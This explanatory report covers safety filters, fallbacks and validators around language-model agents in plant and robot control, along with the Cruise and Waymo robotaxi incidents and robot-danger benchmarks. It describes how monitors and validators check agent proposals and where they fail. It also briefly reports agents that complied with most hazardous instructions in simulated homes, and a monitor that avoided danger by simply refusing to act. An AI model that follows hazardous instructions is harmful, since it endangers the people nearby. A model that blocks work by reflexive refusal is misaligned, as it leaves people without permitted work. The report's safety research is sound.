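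In the main driving test, the model read a text description of the car's position, the obstacles and the road edges, and steered left, right or straight ahead. When the trained filter chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A similarly trained filter that received the exact state instead of text succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable from the starting position. GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced, was not trained for the task and failed in 59.4% of runs with its reasoning set to a minimum.

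The researchers also tested a monitor that learned only whether the *next* action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a recovery policy that worked well on its own didn't substantially improve the success rate, because by the time the next action would cause a crash, it was usually too late to steer away. To intervene in time, the monitor needed to learn which states the agent could still recover from.

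When used alone, that monitor responded to danger by refusing to act, as many chatbot guardrails do. It had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would keep moving.

The trained filter often overestimated its recovery policy's ability to keep the car safe. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the policy could do so, but it rejected only 56% of those from which the policy couldn't. Rejecting too many safe actions would annoy passengers, but approving unsafe ones lets the car drive into situations it can't escape.

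Filtering advice was harder than filtering commands. In a further test, another language model played a human driver, and the filter could only try to persuade it. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary simulated driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one that ignored advice it didn't find urgent. The filter already had the correct manoeuvre in these tests, so it only had to phrase the advice convincingly.

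A learned filter can handle inputs too complex for exact reachability analysis, but without a proof of safety. Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem for language models in control loops. Until such proofs are available, a conventional filter around the language model is the stronger arrangement, at least where engineers can write equations for the physics.

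### What a filter can't guarantee

Even a filter with a safety proof can fail if its model is wrong. If the tank's drain clogs and removes only 0.1 m per minute, the barrier filter still calculates with 0.2 m per minute, and an agent that keeps requesting more water brings the level to 10.2 m. With a fully blocked drain, the water settles at 10.4 m. Ames and colleagues point out that barrier functions pull a system back if noise or modelling errors push it outside the safe set. That helps after a brief disturbance, but a lasting error like this one keeps the tank above its limit.

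The usual remedy is a robust margin, which means designing the filter for the worst error the engineers expect. To protect against a blocked drain, they can assume that it removes nothing:

inflow ≤ 0.5 × (10 − x)

The tank then can't overflow even if the drain is blocked. But when the drain works, the filter can't hold the level above 9.6 m, where the permitted inflow falls to 0.2.

To protect against a gauge that may read 0.6 m low, the engineers have to replace the 10 in the original formula with 9.4. Then, even when the gauge is accurate, the agent can't reach the 9.5 m that the operators want. If the engineers protect against both errors, the agent can't fill the tank above 9.0 m, which leaves the top metre unused. Even this protection isn't enough if the gauge ever reads 0.8 m low.

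Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the tank's inlet pump overheats if it delivers less than 0.3 m per minute. Above 9.8 m, the original barrier formula allows less than that, so the filter has no permitted flow while the pump runs. The engineers have to decide beforehand how to resolve the conflict, for example by letting the filter stop the pump. Singletary and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a backup manoeuvre that suited several limits at once. Their level turn keeps the aircraft away from the airspace boundary without sending it through the floor or the ceiling.

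Finally, a filter protects only against the hazards that somebody has written down. In the tank example, a perfect barrier on the water level would still let an agent fill the tank with the wrong liquid. Singletary and colleagues' filter didn't control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, so they suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Pandya and colleagues' filter learns from outcomes, but it still works only for the definition of failure they chose before training, and it needs a simulator that reproduces those failures reliably.

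## What should happen when the agent fails or must stop?

An agent can freeze or lose its connection, and its safety filter can miss a violation because of a faulty gauge. Engineers therefore decide in advance what the equipment will do without the agent or the filter.

### Fail-safe valves, watchdogs and handover

The simplest fallback is the spring in a tank's inlet valve. Compressed air or an electric current holds the valve open against the spring, so the valve closes if the air hose bursts, the cable is cut or the power fails. Engineers normally reverse the spring on a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor, so that the valve opens when any of these failures occurs.

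A spring doesn't help if the agent freezes, because the power stays on and the valve stays open. Engineers handle this with a *watchdog timer*, a clock that the agent has to reset regularly. If the clock runs out, the local controller stops following the agent's commands. The clock has to run out early enough for that controller to act. With the water at 9.4 m and an inflow of 0.5 m per minute, a two-minute watchdog would be too slow, because the water would reach the limit just as the clock ran out.

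A watchdog timer detects when an agent stops sending signals, but it doesn't detect bad decisions. An agent that sends a wrong command every minute keeps resetting the timer. The reset should come from the agent's own decision cycle, because a separate program on the same computer can keep resetting the timer even after the agent has frozen.

The conventional controller that takes over can cause a jolt. Suppose the agent has held the level at 9.3 m for an hour, with a working drain and an inflow of 0.2. The standby controller has a target of 9.5 m, and one of its terms grows as long as an error persists. If that term grows by 0.02 per minute for each metre of error, it has reached 0.24 after an hour, even though the controller wasn't in charge. With the proportional rule from earlier, the controller would start with an inflow of

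0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.48

and the flow would more than double at once. To prevent this, engineers make the standby controller keep adjusting the growing term so that its output matches the actual inflow. It then takes over at 0.2 and moves gradually towards its own target. This is called *bumpless transfer*. It is the wrong choice when the agent's last command was itself dangerous, because the new controller would begin by repeating it. At 9.8 m with an inflow of 0.5, a jolt is better than a smooth handover.

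### Layers of protection on the tank

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state. On the tank, it could consist of a float switch at 9.5 m, a relay, and a second inlet valve with a spring. When the float rises, the switch breaks the circuit that holds the second valve open, and the spring closes it. This stops the inflow regardless of the agent's commands or its gauge reading.

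The height of the switch depends on how fast the water can rise. With the earlier inlet of 1.2 m per minute and its slow valve, the level rises another 0.42 m after the valve starts closing. A switch at 9.5 m therefore limits the peak to 9.92 m, while a switch at 9.6 m would act too late. If the operators still kept the water at 9.5 m, every small ripple would shut the inlet, so suppose they lower their target to 9.2 m.

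Plants usually have several layers of protection, so that each can catch what the previous one missed:

| Layer | Acts at | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and safety filter | Around 9.2 m | Adjust the inflow | Main gauge, agent's computer, control valve |
| Alarm | 9.3 m | Alerts an operator, who closes the inlet | Main gauge, a person with time to respond |
| SIS | 9.5 m | Closes the second inlet valve | Float switch, relay, second valve |
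| Overflow pipe | 9.95 m | Carries excess water away | A clear pipe that is wide enough |
| Wall around the tank | After a spill | Contains the water | A sound wall |

The first two layers share a gauge. If it reads 0.6 m low, the agent overfills the tank and the alarm stays silent, so the two layers count as one against this fault, which is called a *common-cause failure*. The float switch still works when the gauge is wrong, but a hard frost could disable both the switch and the gauge, and a technician could make the same mistake on both during one visit. Engineers reduce these risks by using different types of sensor, separate power supplies, and different people to test them.

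A power cut is also a common cause, though the springs make it harmless for a single tank. If 200 tanks share a power supply, all 200 inlets close at the same time. No tank overflows, but a town that depends on them may run out of water.

### Restarting after a trip

Engineers call a protective shutdown a *trip*. Suppose the second valve opened and closed almost instantly, and reopened automatically whenever the level fell to 9.4 m. If the agent still requested an inflow of 0.5, the water would rise to the switch in 20 seconds, drain back in 30, then rise again. The SIS would trip more than 1,700 times a day, in effect acting as the tank's ordinary controller until it wore out.

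A trip therefore normally *latches*, meaning the valve stays shut until somebody finds the cause and resets the trip. The agent needs a signal that the trip has happened. Otherwise it keeps requesting more water as the level falls, and restarts the tank at full flow.

### When a stop is not safe

These fallbacks work because a closed inlet doesn't harm the tank. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its backup controller has to keep it flying. Such a design is *fail-operational*, meaning the system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance.

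A driverless car can stop, but where it stops matters. The SAE standard uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle must reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash but, despite its name, doesn't have to minimise risk.

A vehicle may need a fail-operational design, one that keeps working after a fault, to reach a good stopping place. Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, described five levels of fault in a regulatory filing. With a benign fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable fault, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. With a more serious fault, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system steered it away from places such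 as intersections as it slowed down. If it lost the main system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane because it no longer had the working equipment to reach a better place.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact.

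The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise published, traced this movement to two errors. The car's software worked out where the impact had occurred from the last positions it had tracked. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the laser sensors detected only a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place.

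The car finally stopped because the trapped pedestrian impeded its movement. One wheel turned differently from the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that somebody was under the car, although her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident, which makes the case more worrying. Checking each component for malfunctions wouldn't have prevented it, because the problem was what the design allowed the car to do with incomplete information. The car had lost track of a pedestrian and then hit something. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from the remote assistance team before moving again, but the team connected when the car was already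 pulling over. In a plant, a safety instrumented system (SIS) would have latched, keeping the equipment in a safe state until someone reset it.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable, but calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, as she landed in the lane, would have prevented it. A typical human driver would have reacted too late.

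Cruise handled the aftermath badly. Its lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, found that the company played or tried to play the full video for regulators the next day but didn't point out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's cars were more cautious and waited for a person's answer when they were unsure. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, cars waiting for answers blocked streets.

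The outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

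In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but this figure doesn't measure how long the cars had been blocking the road. Waymo later counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

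*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold; one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city cautions that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its busy staff probably recorded too few incidents.

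Asking for help is a good fallback if cars need it at different times. The power cut made many cars need help at once, and the hotline that could have helped clear the road was also overloaded. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because outages had also hit its own facilities. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could mean moving certain cars first, which a fallback designed for one car at a time doesn't take into account.

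Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check. Waymo doesn't report how often its remote assistants told a car not to proceed, so it is hard to judge how much safety the check provided. A state law required companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

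The changes for dark traffic signals don't prevent mass stops with other causes. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

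### The Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016

Conventional equipment can also fail this way. Solar inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, are not AI agents. The ones in this case followed fixed rules that disconnected or paused them in abnormal conditions.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a major power line in southern California. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. The fault itself did not disconnect any solar plant from the grid, but inverters across the region reacted to it, and the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, identified two main causes of the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

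About 700 MW tripped because of a false measurement. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led some inverters to calculate that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 Hz. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, close to the normal 60 Hz. The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, which left no time to measure again. Another 450 MW or so paused because the voltage really had dropped, and took about two minutes to return to full output.

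The 10-millisecond setting came partly from a misunderstanding. A table in the reliability standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, and many manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters had to disconnect. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters may disconnect if necessary to prevent damage to the equipment.

Each inverter's response was safe for the inverter itself, but losing so many at once was a hazard to the grid. If the loss is large enough, the frequency falls until automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. That didn't happen on 16 August, but simulations showed that a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to low voltage.

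One manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed to make inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds before tripping on high frequency. They also agreed to cut the wait before a restart from about five minutes to 150 seconds. Every minute of waiting prolongs the power shortage on the grid, whereas a tank can stay shut until somebody has inspected it.

Similar losses continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes one during another wildfire in October 2017. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four more between March and June 2024. In the first of these, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

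### The price of false trips

A delay prevents trips on brief false readings but also postpones necessary trips. On the tank with the large inlet, a five-second delay would raise the peak from 9.92 m to exactly 10 m, leaving no margin.

Another option is to let several sensors vote. Suppose each float switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trip on any given day, and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond when the water really rises. If the switches fail independently, the results are:

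| Arrangement | False trips | Real rises missed |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | One in 2.7 years | 1 in 100 |
| Two switches, either can trip | One in 1.4 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two switches, both must agree | One in 2,700 years | 1 in 50 |
| Three switches, any two must agree | One in 900 years | 1 in 3,400 |

Two switches improve one column at the expense of the other, while three improve both. The long intervals between false trips are unrealistic, because a shared cause such as a wave in the tank would produce a false trip much sooner. Voting also wouldn't have helped at Blue Cut if every voting device had calculated the frequency from the same distorted wave in the same way.

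False trips affect safety as well as cost. Starting up a plant can be more dangerous than running it, and operators who have seen many false trips may be tempted to bypass the next one.

Whether a vehicle should stop or move depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose moving with a person trapped underneath is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane until somebody has checked the cameras. After a collision, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that somebody is trapped is below about one in a thousand. Stopping does much more harm at a dark traffic light with an ambulance waiting behind, so the car should accept more risk there to clear the way. But it can do that only if it detects the ambulance or gets the information from the city. At the hearing KQED covered in March 2026, Waymo wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts.

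## How well do language-model agents control plants and robots?

When equipment fails in an unfamiliar way, plants usually rely on their operators to keep production going. Suppose the tank is at its target of 9.2 m when the drain clogs and its outflow drops from 0.2 to 0.1 m per minute. The upstream process can't deliver less than 0.2 m per minute, so the level rises by 0.1 m per minute, and after three minutes the float switch at 9.5 m shuts the inlet. This protects the tank but forces the upstream process to stop. An operator can prevent the shutdown by finding a spare drain in the piping diagram and checking in the procedures that it is free to use.

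Conventional fault-tolerant control responds reliably to faults that engineers anticipated. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) suggests using language models for other faults, because they can read the diagrams, cause-and-effect tables, interlock lists and informal procedures that contain the relevant knowledge. The researchers, at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, advise against this approach where simple rules already cover the problem, where only a few faults are possible, or where the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

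### Why not give the model direct control?

Language models are too slow and inconsistent to make good direct controllers. They can also ignore actuator limits or name components that don't exist.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 directly control a laboratory rig with two small heaters and a fan blowing on one of them. The model repeatedly set each heater's power to try to hold their average temperature at a target. Validators sent back proposals that broke the power limits or didn't bring the temperature closer to the target. The model's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulation of the rig, the model's error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the PID controller's 0.21. Vyas and Mercangöz nevertheless call the performance similar.

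On the real rig, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, while the heaters kept running on the previous command. When the model revised a rejected proposal, it used old temperatures, which led to more rejections. In the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters while the model worked, and decisions took 12 seconds on average.

The models also made mistakes in physics. One calculation gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter, and another left out heat losses. One series of temperature predictions followed a straight line and was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

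Delays matter less in slower systems. Vyas and Mercangöz cite a 2023 test in which Song and colleagues found that GPT-4, after seeing a few examples, could control a building's temperature about as well as reinforcement learning. But where a PID controller works, it is faster and far cheaper than a language model. Language models are more useful in the supervisory layer, where the decision is which pump to start or how much production to give up.

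### The model proposes and a validator decides

In the design that the London and Hamburg groups use, conventional controllers keep running the plant, and the language model only proposes changes. A validator decides whether each proposal reaches the equipment. With the clogged drain, and half a minute for each attempt, this could go as follows:

1. Monitoring software notices that the outflow has halved and reports a clogged drain.
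2. A retrieval program looks up the drain in a *knowledge graph*, a database of the plant's equipment, connections and limits. It adds the relevant entries to the model's prompt, including one for the spare drain.
3. The model proposes opening "drain valve 3". The tank has only two drain valves, so the validator rejects the proposal and adds the reason to the next prompt.
4. The model proposes opening valve 2, on the spare drain, by 20%, which would remove 0.05 m per minute. The validator simulates this and finds that the level would still rise from 9.3 m to the float switch in four minutes. It rejects the proposal and reports the shortfall.
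5. The model proposes opening valve 2 by 40%, which would remove 0.1 m per minute. The outflow now matches the inflow, so the validator accepts, and the level stays at 9.35 m.

Engineers have to limit the number of attempts. If they allow four and all four fail, the level has by then reached 9.4 m. A fallback they designed beforehand then closes the inlet, a minute before the float switch would have.

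A *symbolic* check, which compares a proposal with a description of the plant, is enough to reject "drain valve 3". It can establish whether a valve exists, whether a setting is within range, and whether the current operating mode allows the action. These checks take almost no compute, so the model can make many attempts. But they can't show that opening the spare drain by 20% is too little.

A *digital twin* is a simulation that starts from the plant's current state and calculates what a proposed action would do. It catches actions that are permitted but too weak, too slow or harmful elsewhere in the plant. Simulation takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts and precise feedback matters more. According to Vyas and colleagues, the model reaches an acceptable proposal much faster when the feedback includes the limit, the equipment and the size of the violation than when it is a plain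 rejection.

A digital twin, like a safety filter, is limited by its model, so it can test responses only to faults that its builders have modelled.

### Working through a fouled reactor

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the design on two simulated plants. One was a stirred-tank reactor in which two chemicals react and give off heat. Three PID loops control its inflow, liquid level and temperature, and the agent can change only the loops' setpoints.

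In one fault, called fouling, the cooling jacket gradually loses its ability to remove heat. The temperature controller compensates by opening the cooling valve further, until the valve is fully open and the temperature rises anyway. Lowering the temperature setpoint, the obvious response, then has no effect because the valve can't open any further. A symbolic check would still allow the change because the new value is within range, but the digital twin shows that the temperature keeps rising.

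The agent has to reduce the heat instead. Suppose the reaction normally produces 60 units of heat and the cooling system can remove up to 100. If fouling cuts that capacity to 50, the reactor heats up whatever its temperature setpoint is. If the heat produced is proportional to the inflow, cutting the inflow to 80% reduces the heat to 48 units, which the cooling system can remove. The reactor keeps running but makes a fifth less product.

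The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models and allowed five retries:

| Fault in the reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A run counted as a failure if the fallback took over, even if the reactor stayed safe. The number of failures therefore measures how often the model didn't solve the problem, not how often the plant would have had an accident.

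The other plant was a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The agent had to choose a route for the liquid and switch on the right equipment. Over 50 runs with five faults, GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded and GPT-4o-mini succeeded 41 times. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the new route needed, but often the main pump as well. When a sensor failed, it sometimes took the bypass although the main route still worked. Feedback corrected fewer than half of the runs that went wrong with these two faults.

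The mixing task may not need a language model. The knowledge graph already contained the permitted routes and the equipment for each, so an ordinary program could probably have looked up the answer. Vyas and colleagues say they don't mean to replace such programs, but they didn't compare their agent with one.

### Comparing validators on a larger plant

In *OperAItor*, the latest and most informative of these experiments, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor connected to a distillation column, with eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of main and standby pumps, and 11 protective interlocks that the agent couldn't bypass. They created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

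The researchers then compared five arrangements. In one, the plant carried out any proposal with a valid format and settings within range. In another, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. A third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes. The fourth used rule checks, which required the model to cite evidence from a trusted log, name the hazard, and follow the written procedures. The fifth combined the rule checks with a simulation. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped:

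| Model | No further check | Same model as judge | Digital twin | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

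Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

Three of the models cut the number of stops from 18 to seven without any further check. But eight of the 11 scenarios that the agents could usually rescue involved a failed pump with a working standby. A conventional rule that starts the standby when the main pump fails might have prevented most of those stops. The experiment didn't compare the agents with such a rule, so it doesn't show how much the language model adds to ordinary automation.

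Validators helped most when the agent was weak or intervened often. In one scenario, a leak was emptying the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column. An agent without a validator lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the control loop drew off more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. The setpoint was within its permitted range, so it passed the basic format check. With the digital twin, the agent instead reduced the plant's throughput and its need for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

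Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most with rule checks. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, it did nothing without the checks but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with them. Filling in the required record may have led the model to a usable action, in which case the checks worked partly as instructions.

Using the same model as a judge was the least convincing method. Compared with no further check, it led to two more stops in two of the five rows and one fewer in another. A model that reviews its own proposals may repeat its mistakes.

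The digital twin had two advantages that it wouldn't have in a real plant. It was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the active fault, and the plant's clock stopped during each decision. Stopping the clock matters because the plant stops about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to detect this fault, which would leave about five minutes for a response. With the digital twin, GPT-5 nano took an average of two minutes per decision, but Mistral 7B took almost seven, by which time the plant would have stopped.

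Some stops were probably unavoidable for these agents. In four scenarios the condenser, which cools the vapour leaving the column, lost most of its capacity. Vyas and Mercangöz tested single actions and found none that would have kept the plant within its limits. The right response may be an orderly shutdown, although a combination of actions might have worked.

Language models are mainly used because they are supposed to help with faults that nobody listed in advance, but this remains largely untested. All the faults in these experiments came from a list. In the reactor and mixing tests, the monitoring layer supplied the fault to the agent. In OperAItor, the diagnosis software chose from a catalogue that included the right answer, and the twin already contained the fault. A better test would hide some faults from the people who build the knowledge graph and the twin.

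### A small model trained for one reactor

Another approach is to train a small language model to give numerical commands. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, did this for a simulated nuclear reactor. Their model has 360 million parameters, far fewer than a general chatbot. Given the current and target power, it outputs six numbers that describe how to move two groups of control rods.

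Researchers first trained a language model to write valid control-rod commands for a reactor, then to match commands to changes in power. They tested each version in 2,000 simulated runs and measured how close the reactor came to the target power. With 1,000 training examples, 6% of runs ended within 1% of the target. With 100,000 examples, 92% of runs ended within 1% and 97.4% within 5%. None of the runs with 100,000 examples missed by more than 10%, but by the rule of three, 2,000 runs can only rule out a rate of such misses above about one in 670, at 95% confidence.

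The result shows that a language model can learn precise numerical control, but the task was narrow. The rods always started in the same position, and the model issued one command per run without observing the outcome and correcting it, so it isn't yet an agent by the definition used here. Lee and colleagues write that the work doesn't address sensor faults or abnormal operation, and they present the model as one component of a protected system. The model takes only two power levels as input, so it also lacks the main attraction of general models, which is that they can consult a plant's documents.

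### Can models recognise physical danger?

A robot in a home or workshop also has to recognise danger in what its cameras show. Google DeepMind tests this with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on American hospital injury reports and safety standards for industrial robots. They tested leading models from September 2025:

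| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
| Recognise risks in videos | Accuracy 27% below the written test for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% below it for GPT-5 |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second of human raters in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
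| Respect the robot's physical limits when choosing objects | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at recognising danger in a description than at choosing a safe action from an image. In the image task, the instructions might say that a robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both, and the user asks the model to point to the objects the robot can lift. Pointing to an object outside these limits counts as a violation. Mistakes about the shape and type of the robot's gripper were especially common.

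The timing result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the test accepts answers up to half a second after the last moment when an intervention could prevent the injury.

Benchmarks in simulated homes have found similar weaknesses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents tested on *SafeAgentBench*, which includes 450 hazardous tasks, refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. It also describes *IS-Bench*, which checks whether an agent deals with a hazard at the right point in a task. Having the model reason about safety first made it safer but worse at completing tasks, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a task-completion score.

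In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 alongside Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid robot's whole body, and a new safety benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, SiliconANGLE reported. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that takes in video and sound and produces text, so other software has to turn its decisions into movement. The 2025 scores don't show how well these newer models recognise danger.

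A robot may be unsafe even if its model scores highly. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the complete system or determine what a robot may do at a given site. A warehouse robot with a 30 kg load needs different limits from a kitchen robot, even if both run the same model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models can detect people entering a robot's work area and are meant to stop, but this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need something like the barrier around Digit.

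### Have stronger models changed the results?

Stronger models have usually done better, though not always at control itself. In a second experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz gave models a map of a plant's operating states and asked for a route from a fault back to normal operation. They used 20 random maps of each of ten sizes. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five retries, whereas a small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps and often repeated routes that the validator had already rejected. A standard search algorithm would have found the shortest route every time. On the simulated heaters, however, GPT-4o's average error was 0.82 degrees, compared with 0.62 for the older GPT-3.5.

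The OperAItor experiments also suggest that better diagnosis doesn't guarantee better action. GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. But when Vyas and Mercangöz tried both models on six scenarios that had ended in failure, neither the larger model nor extra documentation consistently helped. In several trials, both models kept proposing to return more liquid to the column while the drum supplying it was running dry.

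Physical safety depends on the amount of computation as well as the model. In ASIMOV-2.0, models generally respected a robot's limits better when they had more time to reason. Models that Jindal and colleagues trained specifically on such limits did better than all the leading general models. But larger models and longer reasoning take time, and the smaller, faster models that suit a robot's onboard computer generally scored lower. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must match their decisions to the speed of the physical world.

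None of the plant experiments used a leading model from 2026. The newest models tested were small members of the GPT-5 family, so current models may well choose better actions. They would still need an accurate digital twin of the plant and enough time to use it, and they could not repair a failed condenser by changing setpoints.

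## What does the record of driverless vehicles show?

Language-model agents have mostly controlled simulated plants, but driverless taxis have worked among the public for years, and their failures are documented. In the US, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if the fix is only a software update. This section examines Waymo's record. Its results don't carry over to other companies' cars, which run different software.

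### Crashes compared with human drivers

About a third of Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 were in Phoenix, and most of the rest were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
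|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could have affected so small a count, which is compatible with a true reduction of between about 85% and 99% if the human figure is right. The figure for all injuries is more certain because it comes from about 180 Waymo crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful test.

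The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, which the car can do less to prevent.

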